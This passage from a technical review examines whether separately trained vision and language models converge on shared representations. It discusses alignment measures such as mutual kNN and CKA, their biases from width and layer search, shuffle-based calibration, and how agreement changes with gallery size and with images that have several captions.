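They also tried to find out whether the match reflects finer distinctions. They used 1,000 prompts, each with two computer-generated images and a record of which one people preferred. For every pair of models, the preferred images matched the prompts better than the rejected ones. But this compares one set of 1,000 images with another, and a rejected image may lack something the prompt asked for, so models that agreed only on the main contents of a scene could produce the same result.

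### Which layers agree, and in how many dimensions

The best-matching pair of layers is usually late in both networks. He and colleagues found that the earliest layers predicted each other poorly and that the match improved with depth. Early language layers could still predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well. This is probably because a caption names the objects from the start, while a vision model has to identify them from pixels.

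Herbst and colleagues used mutual kNN to compare every layer of a vision model with every layer of a language model. Their best WIT score, 0.143, came from comparing layer 21 of DINOv3 with layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the best score and sometimes scored far below it, so a study of final layers alone can miss much of the agreement. This pattern fits Doshi and colleagues' theory that abstract content is in the middle layers.

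Herbst and colleagues then reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, keeping only the directions along which a model's vectors vary most. On WIT, most pairs of models kept their full alignment, or gained slightly, with only 40% of the variance. About 100 dimensions were enough, although every language model has well over a thousand. With far fewer, alignment collapsed. On DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long, careful descriptions, more of the variance had to be kept, but 100 dimensions on the language side still preserved most of the alignment.

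The compression tests paired DINOv2 only with language models, so they do not establish that the models share about 100 dimensions and that the others are specific to each modality. A hundred dimensions may be enough to find the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items in almost any model. If so, two language models would also keep their alignment after the same compression. Balestriero and LeCun offer some more direct evidence from image and text networks they trained separately. After the best rotation, the correlation between the two networks was 0.70 along the text network's main direction of variation and only about 0.1 by the sixtieth. They note that noise in the weaker directions would produce the same pattern.

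### How high the scores are by comparison

For comparison, Herbst and colleagues also measured pairs of models of the same modality and models trained jointly on images and text. In the pairs of separately trained image and text models, they combined DINOv2 or DINOv3 with the text-embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B or NV-Embed-v2.

These pairs reached scores above 0.3 on both COCO and DOCCI, again with 1,024 items and k = 10. That is about twice the highest score on WIT, whose captions are short and often say little about the image. Koepke and colleagues report that the most common captions in the full WIT collection are "coat of arms" and "Town hall", but these words don't describe what a particular town hall looks like. The low scores on WIT are therefore partly due to its captions. Even with better captions, though, these pairs score lower than pairs of models of the same modality, which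 reach about 0.5.

The next table gives the scores between the image and text vectors of three jointly trained models. SigLIP 2 is a later model related to CLIP, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B is a recent model for searching images and text together.

| Jointly trained model | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

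On COCO and DOCCI, the separately trained pairs beat CLIP and SigLIP 2 but not Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. Herbst and colleagues used the best pair of layers for the separately trained models and the final layer for the jointly trained ones, but found that this made almost no difference. DOCCI is a slightly unfair test of CLIP and SigLIP 2 because its descriptions exceed their maximum input length, so the researchers had to split the descriptions into chunks and average the vectors. COCO captions are short enough not to need splitting.

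Two models with no joint training can outscore CLIP on mutual kNN, but this doesn't mean that they can match images with captions as well as CLIP can. CLIP's training rewards it for matching each image with its own caption, and doesn't directly reward the agreement between neighbours that mutual kNN measures. SigLIP 2 was also built for matching images with text, yet it scores 0.079 on WIT, lower than DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B do as a pair. Compared with the same-modality scores, the agreement between image and text models is substantial but clearly incomplete.

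### Whether better language models still align better

On whether alignment keeps rising as language models improve, the two most detailed studies appear to disagree.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original WIT comparison with 55 language models: the 19 that Huh and colleagues used and 36 newer ones, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They rated the models on six benchmarks. HellaSwag tests common sense by having a model pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and Wikitext measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles. The other four are ARC (science questions), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and LogiQA2 (logic puzzles).

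For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line relating the 19 older models' scores to their alignment with DINOv2. They then used this line to predict the alignment of the newer models. If aᵢ is a newer model's actual alignment, âᵢ the prediction and ā the newer models' average, the success of the prediction is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse. The table shows results averaged over four sizes of DINOv2.

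| Benchmark | Fit to the 19 older models | Prediction for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The old trend partly holds on HellaSwag and Wikitext but not on the other four benchmarks. Newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original 19 models, on those four generally don't align better with DINOv2.

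One possible explanation is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It can raise a model's benchmark scores without making its representations more like a vision model's. Koepke and colleagues therefore tested 25 recent models without post-training and 20 with it. The old trend line failed for both groups on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Wikitext, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. The failure also makes the positive results in the table look weaker. The line may have predicted some of the difference between the two groups without correctly ranking the models within either.

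The result doesn't depend on mutual kNN either. With RSA and CKA, both corrected for chance, the prediction failed on all six benchmarks. The CKA result adds little evidence, since the older models showed only a weak trend on that measure.

However, a negative R² can show that the old trend has broken down without showing that alignment has stopped rising. Suppose the old line predicts alignments of 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 for three new models, and the actual values are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. Alignment still rises with capability, and the predicted and actual values are perfectly correlated. But R² is −13.5, because the increase is half as steep as predicted and every prediction is too high. Stronger evidence for a plateau comes from smooth curves that Koepke and colleagues fitted to the RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models. These curves can follow a trend of any shape, and they flatten out over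 the range of the recent models.

Herbst and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that alignment still rises with benchmark scores in newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. They measured the alignment of 21 language models with DINOv3 on three sets of captions. Its correlation with MMLU scores was 0.66 on DOCCI, 0.46 on WIT and 0.26 on CC3M, a set of web images with short, machine-written captions. Only the first two were statistically significant. The correlation with ARC scores was 0.73 on DOCCI, while the correlation with GSM8K scores was not significant. Caption length alone doesn't explain the result, since the MMLU correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length.

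| | Koepke and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Four sizes of DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| Language models | 19 older and 36 newer, treated separately | 21 older and newer, treated together |
| Captions | WIT | WIT, CC3M and DOCCI |
| Test | Does a line fitted to older models predict newer ones? | Do alignment and benchmark scores correlate across all models? |

The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, mathematical ability predicts alignment poorly, and the trend on WIT is now weak at best. They differ mainly on what happens with good captions. Herbst and colleagues' test can't settle that, because their 21 models include both old ones such as BLOOMZ and recent ones such as Qwen3. If alignment rose from the weakest models to the middling ones and then stayed flat, the correlation across all 21 would still be clearly positive. A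 correlation among the recent models alone would be more informative.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.85, and one of 0.46 has an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.74. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because models from the same family are not independent. The difference between DOCCI and WIT could therefore be partly chance, although a better language model would plausibly gain little from a caption like "Town hall".

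The evidence suggests that alignment rose with capability up to about the level of the strongest models in the original study, but nobody has clearly shown a further rise since. With good captions, alignment may still be rising. Applying Koepke and colleagues' test to DOCCI, with older and newer models analyzed separately, would do much to settle the question. It would still exclude the strongest commercial models, because the measurement requires access to a model's internal vectors.

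### Size, training method and visual knowledge

Size by itself seems to matter little among recent models. Balestriero and LeCun compared language models with DINOv2 on WIT. Qwen2.5 scored 0.118 with 7 billion parameters, 0.130 with 32 billion and 0.154 with 72 billion. Llama 3 scored 0.145 with 8 billion and 0.151 with 70 billion. The smaller Llama beat a Qwen model four times its size, and making Llama almost nine times larger added only 0.006 to its score.

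The training method can matter more. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with just 109 million parameters to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same web image. It scored 0.184, higher than any language model they tested. The same network scored 0.111 when trained on the same texts to predict the next word. The encoder had some advantages over ordinary language models, because another model wrote most of the descriptions from the images and, as in the smaller caption experiment, training relied on knowing which descriptions belonged together. Its score also varied between training runs, and one run reached only 0.121. Still, the result shows that a text model can align well with a vision model without being large or generally capable.

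Better language models do seem to become more "visual" in another sense. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, tested whether a language model's vectors for the names or descriptions of things help to recognise those things in photographs. They learned a linear map from the language model's vectors to DINOv2's, using some classes of animals, aircraft and other objects. They then classified photographs of classes left out of this training, such as other species of bird, by finding the class whose mapped text vector was closest to the image's vector.

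With arbitrary codes in place of text, accuracy was 4.5%. With class names alone, it was 14.2% for BERT-Large, an older model that learned by filling in missing words, and 42.8% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Across language models, accuracy correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (correlation 0.77). Models trained to predict the next word also did better than those trained to fill in missing words, by 2.7 percentage points on average, even when Ruthardt and colleagues compared models of the same size trained on the same data.

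This is consistent with the plateau on WIT, because the fitted map can pick out the visual information in a language model's vectors and ignore the rest, while mutual kNN uses everything in the vectors to decide which captions are neighbours. A better language model may encode more about what a given bird looks like, and so do better on the fitted-map test, without arranging captions any more like a vision model arranges photographs.

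## How much of the measured similarity is an effect of model size

Larger models usually have longer vectors and more layers than smaller ones. If either raises a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common, a plot of similarity against capability will slope upwards whether or not the models are converging. Gröger and colleagues tested for this, first on random numbers and then on models from the original study. Maria Brbić, one of the researchers, says in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from her university, EPFL, that they began by asking why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that have never seen data.

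### Why wide models look alike by chance

CKA starts from a table that pairs every feature (every entry of the vector) in one model with every feature in the other. Each cell holds a covariance, which measures how far the two features rise and fall together over the n items. If the models are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero. The measured ones are not, because any finite sample contains coincidences. For independent features with a variance of 1, the square of each measured covariance averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up the squares, so positive and negative coincidences can't cancel out. With d_x features in one model and d_y in the other, the expected total is

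E‖C‖² = d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of measured covariances.

For two unrelated models with 1,000 features each and 1,024 items, this total is about 978. CKA then divides by similar totals for each model compared with itself, but that removes only part of the growth. If both models have d features and are compared on n items, a baseline of order d/n remains. For independent Gaussian features, it is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated representations would score about 0.11 with 128 features each, 0.5 with 1,024 and 0.8 with 4,096.

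Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so the kernel has large values on its diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and values near zero everywhere else. Any two kernels like this look much the same, even if the items in one are not matched to the same items in the other.

Researchers already knew about this bias. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA scores depended heavily on the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity. The bias also matters for methods that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026)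 warns that unrelated models can get high scores in such tests. One of these methods compares models on only 200 samples.

The features of real models are not independent, and much of their variance lies in relatively few directions, so their baseline is usually lower than the Gaussian formula suggests. The baseline still depends on width. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within the same family on the same 1,024 images, and the score two models could reach by chance rose with their combined width (correlation 0.88).

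Model size can also inflate the measured similarity when two models really do share something. Suppose half of the variance in each representation comes from a common source and the other half is independent noise, so that the true CKA is 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of items, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors gain dimensions.

The chance level of mutual kNN doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, because the measure uses only which items are neighbours. It is k/(n − 1), and researchers can keep k and n the same across models of different widths. RSA doesn't drift with width either, because it excludes the diagonal by using only pairs of different items, and a correlation is unaffected by the average level of the distances.

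### Why searching through layers raises the score

Deeper models also give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the highest score. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs, while models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. Even if every score were due to chance, the highest of 1,920 would tend to be higher than the highest of 384.

Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

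μ + C · σ · √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The square root and the logarithm make this grow slowly. Going from 384 pairs to 1,920 raises the second term by only about 13%, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the search picks its maximum from scores that are already too high.

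Taking the best score from many layer pairs should inflate mutual kNN only slightly. With 1,024 items and k = 10, chance scores average 0.0098 and, if the items behave independently, typically vary by about 0.001. The best of several hundred layer pairs would then score around 0.013 by chance, far below 0.16, the highest score Huh and colleagues reported.

### Finding a new zero by shuffling

The remedy is to measure what chance would produce for each particular pair of models, including the search through layers:

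1. Compute the score as usual, for example the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, recompute every pair of layers, and take the highest score again. Use the same shuffle for every layer, so that the layers within a model stay related to each other.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and find the value c at the 95th percentile.
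4. Make c the new zero and rescale so that a perfect score remains 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − c) / (1 − c))

In a hypothetical example with only 19 shuffles, there are 20 values including the real score, and the 95th percentile is the 19th from the lowest. If the real score is the highest, c is the highest shuffled score.

| Invented pair of models | Measure | Real score | Highest shuffled score | Calibrated score |
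|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | CKA | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Large | CKA | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Small | Mutual kNN | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Large | Mutual kNN | 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.14 |

For the large pair, the calibrated CKA is (0.61 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.25, the same as for the small pair. The higher baseline accounts for all of the rise in raw CKA. The rise in mutual kNN remains after calibration because its baseline hardly changed.

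The shuffled scores need to go through the same search as the real one. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models. Correcting the maximum itself removed this effect. In other simulations, the method found similarity in unrelated data no more than 5% of the time, as intended, and detected real shared structure when it was strong enough. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased version.

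### What remains in real models

Gröger and colleagues then returned to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
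|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Unbiased CKA removes the diagonal terms that cause most of the width effect, but it still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, so width probably doesn't explain the whole trend in CKA. The search through layers is the obvious other candidate, but Gröger and colleagues don't report how much each correction contributed.

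They conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears. That is fair for unbiased CKA, but the correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA shows that a weaker trend remains. Their comparison of trends omits RSA, which would have been a useful further check because it is a global measure without the width problem. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures, so calibration only calls into question whether global similarity grows with capability.

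This does limited damage to Huh and colleagues' case, because they relied mainly on mutual kNN, which barely changed in the audit, and had reported only a very weak trend with CKA. (A weak trend can still have a correlation of 0.86, because correlation measures how consistently a value rises, not how steeply.) The audit is more of a problem for anyone who takes a rising CKA as evidence that larger models share more of their overall structure.

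Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an *Aristotelian* one, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are. They say this refines the original claim rather than refuting it. Two models with exactly the same geometry would also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa.

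Gröger and colleagues' evidence that distances don't converge comes from a version of CKA in which similarity falls off with distance at an adjustable rate. At the steepest setting, where only very close items count as similar, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were about zero. But this setting may be too steep to test whether distances converge. The original protocol scales all vectors to length 1, and Koepke and colleagues report that the nearest neighbour of a Wikipedia image in DINOv2 has an average cosine similarity of 0.80. If Gröger and colleagues used the same scaling, two images that close would get a similarity of about 0.000000002. Almost every item would then be similar only to itself, and the measure would contain hardly any information about distances or neighbours. At gentler settings they found alignment above chance, although it stopped rising with capability.

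### A global measure that ignores distances

Another weakness of comparing mutual kNN with CKA is that the measures differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and uses only which items are neighbors, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. When one keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be the cause. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the two missing combinations, a global measure that ignores distances and a local one that uses them.

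Their global measure uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. An algorithm builds the tree by going through the pairs of items from closest to farthest apart and linking any two that are not yet connected, even indirectly. A tree of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both models' trees. With shuffled captions, a given link has a 2/n probability of appearing in the other tree, so the expected score for 1,024 items is about 0.002.

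Suppose one model places four items P, Q, R and S on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. With k = 1, P and Q are each other's nearest neighbour, and so are R and S. The tree has to connect these two pairs, which it does with the link Q–R. If another model swaps R and S, mutual kNN between the two models is still a perfect 1, but the second tree contains Q–S instead of Q–R, so the trees share only two of their three links.

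For the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap was always significantly above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968, so the two measures ranked the pairs almost identically. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

The correlation may be so high partly because the two measures overlap by construction. The tree always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, because the item is still unconnected when the tree-building algorithm reaches that link. At most two items can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore share many links without agreeing at all on how the larger groups are connected. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long and that the tree doesn't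 capture the full global geometry. Counting only the links that join separate groups would be a more convincing test of global agreement.

### Requiring the distances to match

To bring in distances, You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and the same trees but gave each shared link a weight. They first divided each model's distances by the 90th percentile of its distances, so that the overall scale didn't matter. The weight of a link between items i and j is then

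w = exp( −|log D_X(i, j) − log D_Y(i, j)| / τ )

where D_X and D_Y are the rescaled distances in the two models, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances are equal, the weight is 1. The smaller τ is, the faster the weight drops as they diverge. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original calibrated score remained on average.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if distances differ by 1% | Weight if they differ by 10% | Mutual kNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
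|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall almost in parallel, which supports the view that using distances matters more than the scale. The pattern was similar when You and colleagues used cosine similarities or another distance measure, and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

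The fall to about 6% is less striking than it sounds, because a tolerance of 0.01 heavily penalises differences of only a few per cent. Even two quite similar models might fail such a test. You et al. don't report the result for two vision models or two language models, so we can't tell whether 6% is unusually low.

Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, so they also tested whether the trend with capability weakens. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and the local score was 0.91 when distances didn't count, 0.74 at a tolerance of 1, and 0.27 at 0.01. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor could not cause this drop, because rank correlations depend only on order. Noise could, because when few links keep much weight, the score depends on a small number of close matches and the order of the models becomes less reliable. For vision models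 the corresponding figures were 0.76, 0.78 and 0.62, so larger vision models tended to agree more with language models even at a tolerance of 0.01. The safer conclusion is that convergence in distances is weaker rather than absent.

Neighbours and distances are also more closely related than the Aristotelian hypothesis suggests. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) point out that, under suitable conditions and with enough items, the complete order of the distances determines a representation up to rotation and scale. Two models that agreed on the whole order would therefore also have the same distances, apart from overall scale. Models can share neighbours without sharing distances only because they agree on a limited part of the order.

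### What a score above chance can mean

Together, the two studies make it very unlikely that agreement about neighbours is a by-product of long vectors or many layers. They also show that this agreement generally increases with capability among the models tested. But You and colleagues used the same images, captions and models as Gröger and colleagues, so their image-text results are not an independent replication. Because the language models are all from older families, the results don't show whether alignment has levelled off since.

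Calibration sets the zero point of the scale, but a score well above zero can still be far from 1. Most of the 204 pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the models in each of these pairs are related, but it doesn't measure how closely. In a gallery of 15 million items, Koepke and colleagues found agreement about 800 times the chance level, but only about 1% of neighbours matched. Two identical representations would share all their neighbours in a gallery of any size. Koepke and colleagues also object that comparing ten neighbours among about 1,000 items is a coarse test.

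Even if a measure correctly gives zero for unrelated representations, its higher scores may be inaccurate. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. "Unbiased CKA" is a ratio of unbiased estimates, but the ratio is still biased. They argue that a shuffled baseline can correct overconfident claims of similarity but cannot remove the bias that comes from testing models on a limited sample of inputs. Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If some are related, such as several photographs of one building, researchers need to keep those groups intact when shuffling.

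The biggest limitation of shuffling is that it destroys every connection between images and captions at once. An image of a skier may end up with a caption about a coat of arms, so two models can beat that baseline just by separating broad topics such as sport and heraldry. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding comparison. They gave every image in a COCO gallery the caption of a similar image, so an image of a skier might get the caption of another skier.

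They began with DINOv2 and the sentence encoder from Maniparambil and colleagues' shuffling test, in which CKA fell to 0.46 when a random 20% of the images got wrong captions. When they replaced every image's caption with a similar one, CKA was still 0.66. Some of the new captions fitted their images, but two human annotators both judged about 61% of them wrong. On a sample of pairs that both had rejected, the similar captions kept 90% of their CKA advantage over random ones.

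Weng and colleagues also tested 22 models built to match images with text. When captions were swapped between similar items, neighbour agreement (with k = 50) kept about three quarters of its advantage over random captions, while the rate at which the models ranked an image's assigned caption first kept only about a tenth. CKA is especially insensitive to such swaps because it gives little weight to pairs of items that are close together. In the test with DINOv2, pairs among each other's ten nearest caption neighbours made up 1.7% of all pairs but contributed only 0.26% of the CKA score.

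## Whether the agreement holds in large and many-to-many datasets

Almost all the scores so far come from galleries of about 1,000 images with one caption each. Real collections contain millions of images, many of them nearly alike, and people could describe each one in many ways. Koepke and colleagues tested whether image and text models still agree under those conditions. An earlier version of their paper suggested that the two kinds of model may learn equally rich but different representations. The current version is more cautious. It adds CKA and RSA scores, which stay almost level in some tests where the mutual kNN score falls sharply.

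### Why a larger gallery is a finer test

Suppose a dataset pairs a photograph of a small red car, seen from the front, with a caption that names the make. If the gallery has 1,000 items and only one other car, both models will probably place that car nearest, because no other item is as similar. In a gallery of a million items with many cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make, paired with a photograph taken from the side. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they are different items, so the score at k = 1 drops from 1 to 0.

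Keeping k at 10 while the gallery grows therefore makes the test finer-grained. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% or so of a gallery of 1,024 items, but less than a millionth of a gallery of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and looked for their neighbours in galleries of up to a million Wikipedia pairs, or 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images with accompanying text. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions. With a million Wikipedia pairs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

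As the neighbours got closer, the two models agreed on fewer of them.

| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Scores between models of the same modality fell much less. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 in every Wikipedia gallery, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison, but scores were also fairly stable between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different developers and were trained in different ways. Across the same range of galleries, same-modality scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the image-text score fell by a factor of about 50.

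Koepke and colleagues also tried larger models and other families of language models, and they searched again for the best layers at each gallery size. They used Google's Gemini to write new captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. The longer captions raised the scores, but with each of these changes the scores still fell as the gallery grew. Even CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions, lost its agreement with OpenLLaMA in larger galleries.

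The score stays roughly stable if k grows with the gallery. With k = n/100, the test measures how much the closest 1% of items overlap, which means comparing 10,000 neighbours in a gallery of a million. The link with language-model capability also depends on k. Among a million items, it largely disappears at k = 10 but remains at k = n/100.

Measured agreement still falls as the dataset grows, even after correcting for chance. Subtracting the chance score at k = 10 leaves 0.125 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million. The correction also doesn't make the original test more fine-grained.

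### How coarse the agreement is

The stable score at k = n/100 fits Koepke and colleagues' view that what the models share is broad categories, but a simple calculation suggests that they share somewhat more. Suppose two models agreed perfectly on broad categories and ordered the items within each category at random. If each category had 74 members in the small gallery, two random sets of ten from the same category would have on average 10/74 of their items in common, which matches the observed score of 0.135. In a gallery of 15 million, the same categories would have over a million members each, and the score would be about 0.00001, hundreds of times lower than the actual 0.008.

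Some of that excess is probably spurious. Koepke and colleagues examined the few exact matches in their largest galleries and found that most were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

*From Plato to Aristotle* measures the effect of gallery size more systematically, using nested COCO galleries of 256 to 16,384 images. At k = 10, the median score of 15 image-text pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew. The table shows how fast scores fell for different kinds of pair, as the slope of log score against log gallery size.

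| Pair | Median slope | Effect of doubling the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −1.00 | Score halves |
| Image model and language model | −0.57 | Score falls by about a third |
| Two image models | −0.21 | Score falls by about a seventh |
| Two language models differing only in their random start | −0.01 | Almost no change |

Models that shared only broad categories would have a slope of −1, the same as chance. The image-text slope lies between −1 and the slope for two image models. This suggests that agreement weakens gradually as the distinctions get finer, rather than stopping at a single level.

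*From Plato to Aristotle* argues, as a correction to Koepke and colleagues, that the collapse comes at least partly from testing at a finer scale. In its COCO data, scores at k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4% when k was the same fraction of the gallery. But Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger gallery tests finer structure, and their own scores are similarly stable when k = n/100. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in facts. A score of 0.135 measures agreement about the closest 1% of items, not about nearest neighbours in general.

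ImageNet's class labels allow a more direct test of whether models agree within categories. In the earlier version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues used one query image from each of 1,000 classes and a gallery with up to 49 other images per class. Gemini wrote the captions, which averaged 981 words. With the largest gallery, the nearest neighbour belonged to the right class for 46.1% of queries in DINOv2 and 58.0% in OpenLLaMA. The two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about 11% of queries. They also shared some mistakes, such as matching a bookshop to a library.

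Koepke and colleagues emphasise that the 11% is much lower than the rates for finding the right class. But it is also well above what class agreement alone could produce. If both models always found the same class but picked randomly among its 49 images, they would pick the same image for about 2% of queries. When the caption was only the name of the class, agreement fell to nearly zero, as expected if the text doesn't distinguish between images of the same class. So with detailed captions, the models agree a little about individual images within a class, though far less than about classes.

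### When one image has many valid captions

A larger gallery contains more similar items. A separate problem is that one image can have many correct captions, and one caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues tested this with CycleReward, a dataset with 11 machine-written captions for each real image and, in a second part, 12 generated images for each text prompt. They started with one caption per image and added the others one at a time, then did the same with the images for each prompt.

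| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA | Adding images per caption | Adding captions per image |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.110 → 0.008 |
| CKA, range over all steps | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| RSA, range over all steps | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.40 |

The sharp fall in mutual kNN follows almost entirely from how the measure works. When an image has 11 captions, each caption has ten others that describe the same picture. The vision model has just one vector for that picture, so its ten nearest neighbours must be other pictures. If a caption's ten nearest neighbours are the other captions of its own picture, the overlap is zero, even when the two models agree perfectly on how different pictures relate to one another.

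The pattern also appears in natural data. In the English part of WIT, about 7% of the captions belong to more than one image, and about 25% of the images have more than one caption. Koepke and colleagues selected 4,975 captions with five different images each, and the same number of images with five different captions each. Mutual kNN again fell as they added the extra images or captions.

Adding captions to a gallery can't change how a trained model represents the items already there. The CycleReward result is therefore a finding about mutual kNN, which assumes each item has one correct counterpart. The earlier version of the paper left open whether the fall in the score showed real misalignment or a limitation of the measure. Because the CKA and RSA scores stayed level, the current version concludes that the geometry the two models share appears unchanged.

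That conclusion is reasonable for the relations between different pictures, but it doesn't cover the relations between captions of the same picture. With 1,000 images and 11 captions each, for example, pairs of captions from the same image would make up only about 0.1% of all caption pairs, too few to affect CKA or RSA noticeably. A single photograph also gives no basis for judging which of its captions should be closest together.

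The same effect may explain part of the fall in large galleries. Removing identical captions still leaves many differently worded ones that fit a picture equally well, and these become more common as the gallery grows.

### Averaging several captions

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, also studied images with several captions, and reached a conclusion more favourable to agreement. They averaged the language model's vectors for up to five COCO captions of the same image, then measured how well a linear map could predict these averages from DINOv2's vectors, and vice versa. The match improved with each added caption, and also when they averaged DINOv2's vectors for several images generated from the same caption.

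In their longer study, He and colleagues added machine-written paraphrases and more generated images. Predictions of the caption vectors kept improving as they averaged up to about ten captions, and the gain from averaging images levelled off at about seven. When they shuffled the pairs, the scores stayed near zero however many vectors they averaged, so averaging alone doesn't create a match.

He and colleagues had expected averaging to blur detail, and they interpret the improvement as evidence of a shared core of meaning. A simpler account is that averaging removes noise. Suppose half the variance in a caption's vector reflects the scene and the other half reflects that caption's particular wording, independently of the other captions. Even a perfect prediction of the scene part would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with the vector of one caption. With the average of m captions, the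 correlation would be

1 / √(1 + 1/m)

which is 0.91 for five captions and 0.95 for ten. The correlation rises quickly and then levels off, much as in the experiment, although the vectors of the individual captions match the image no better than before.

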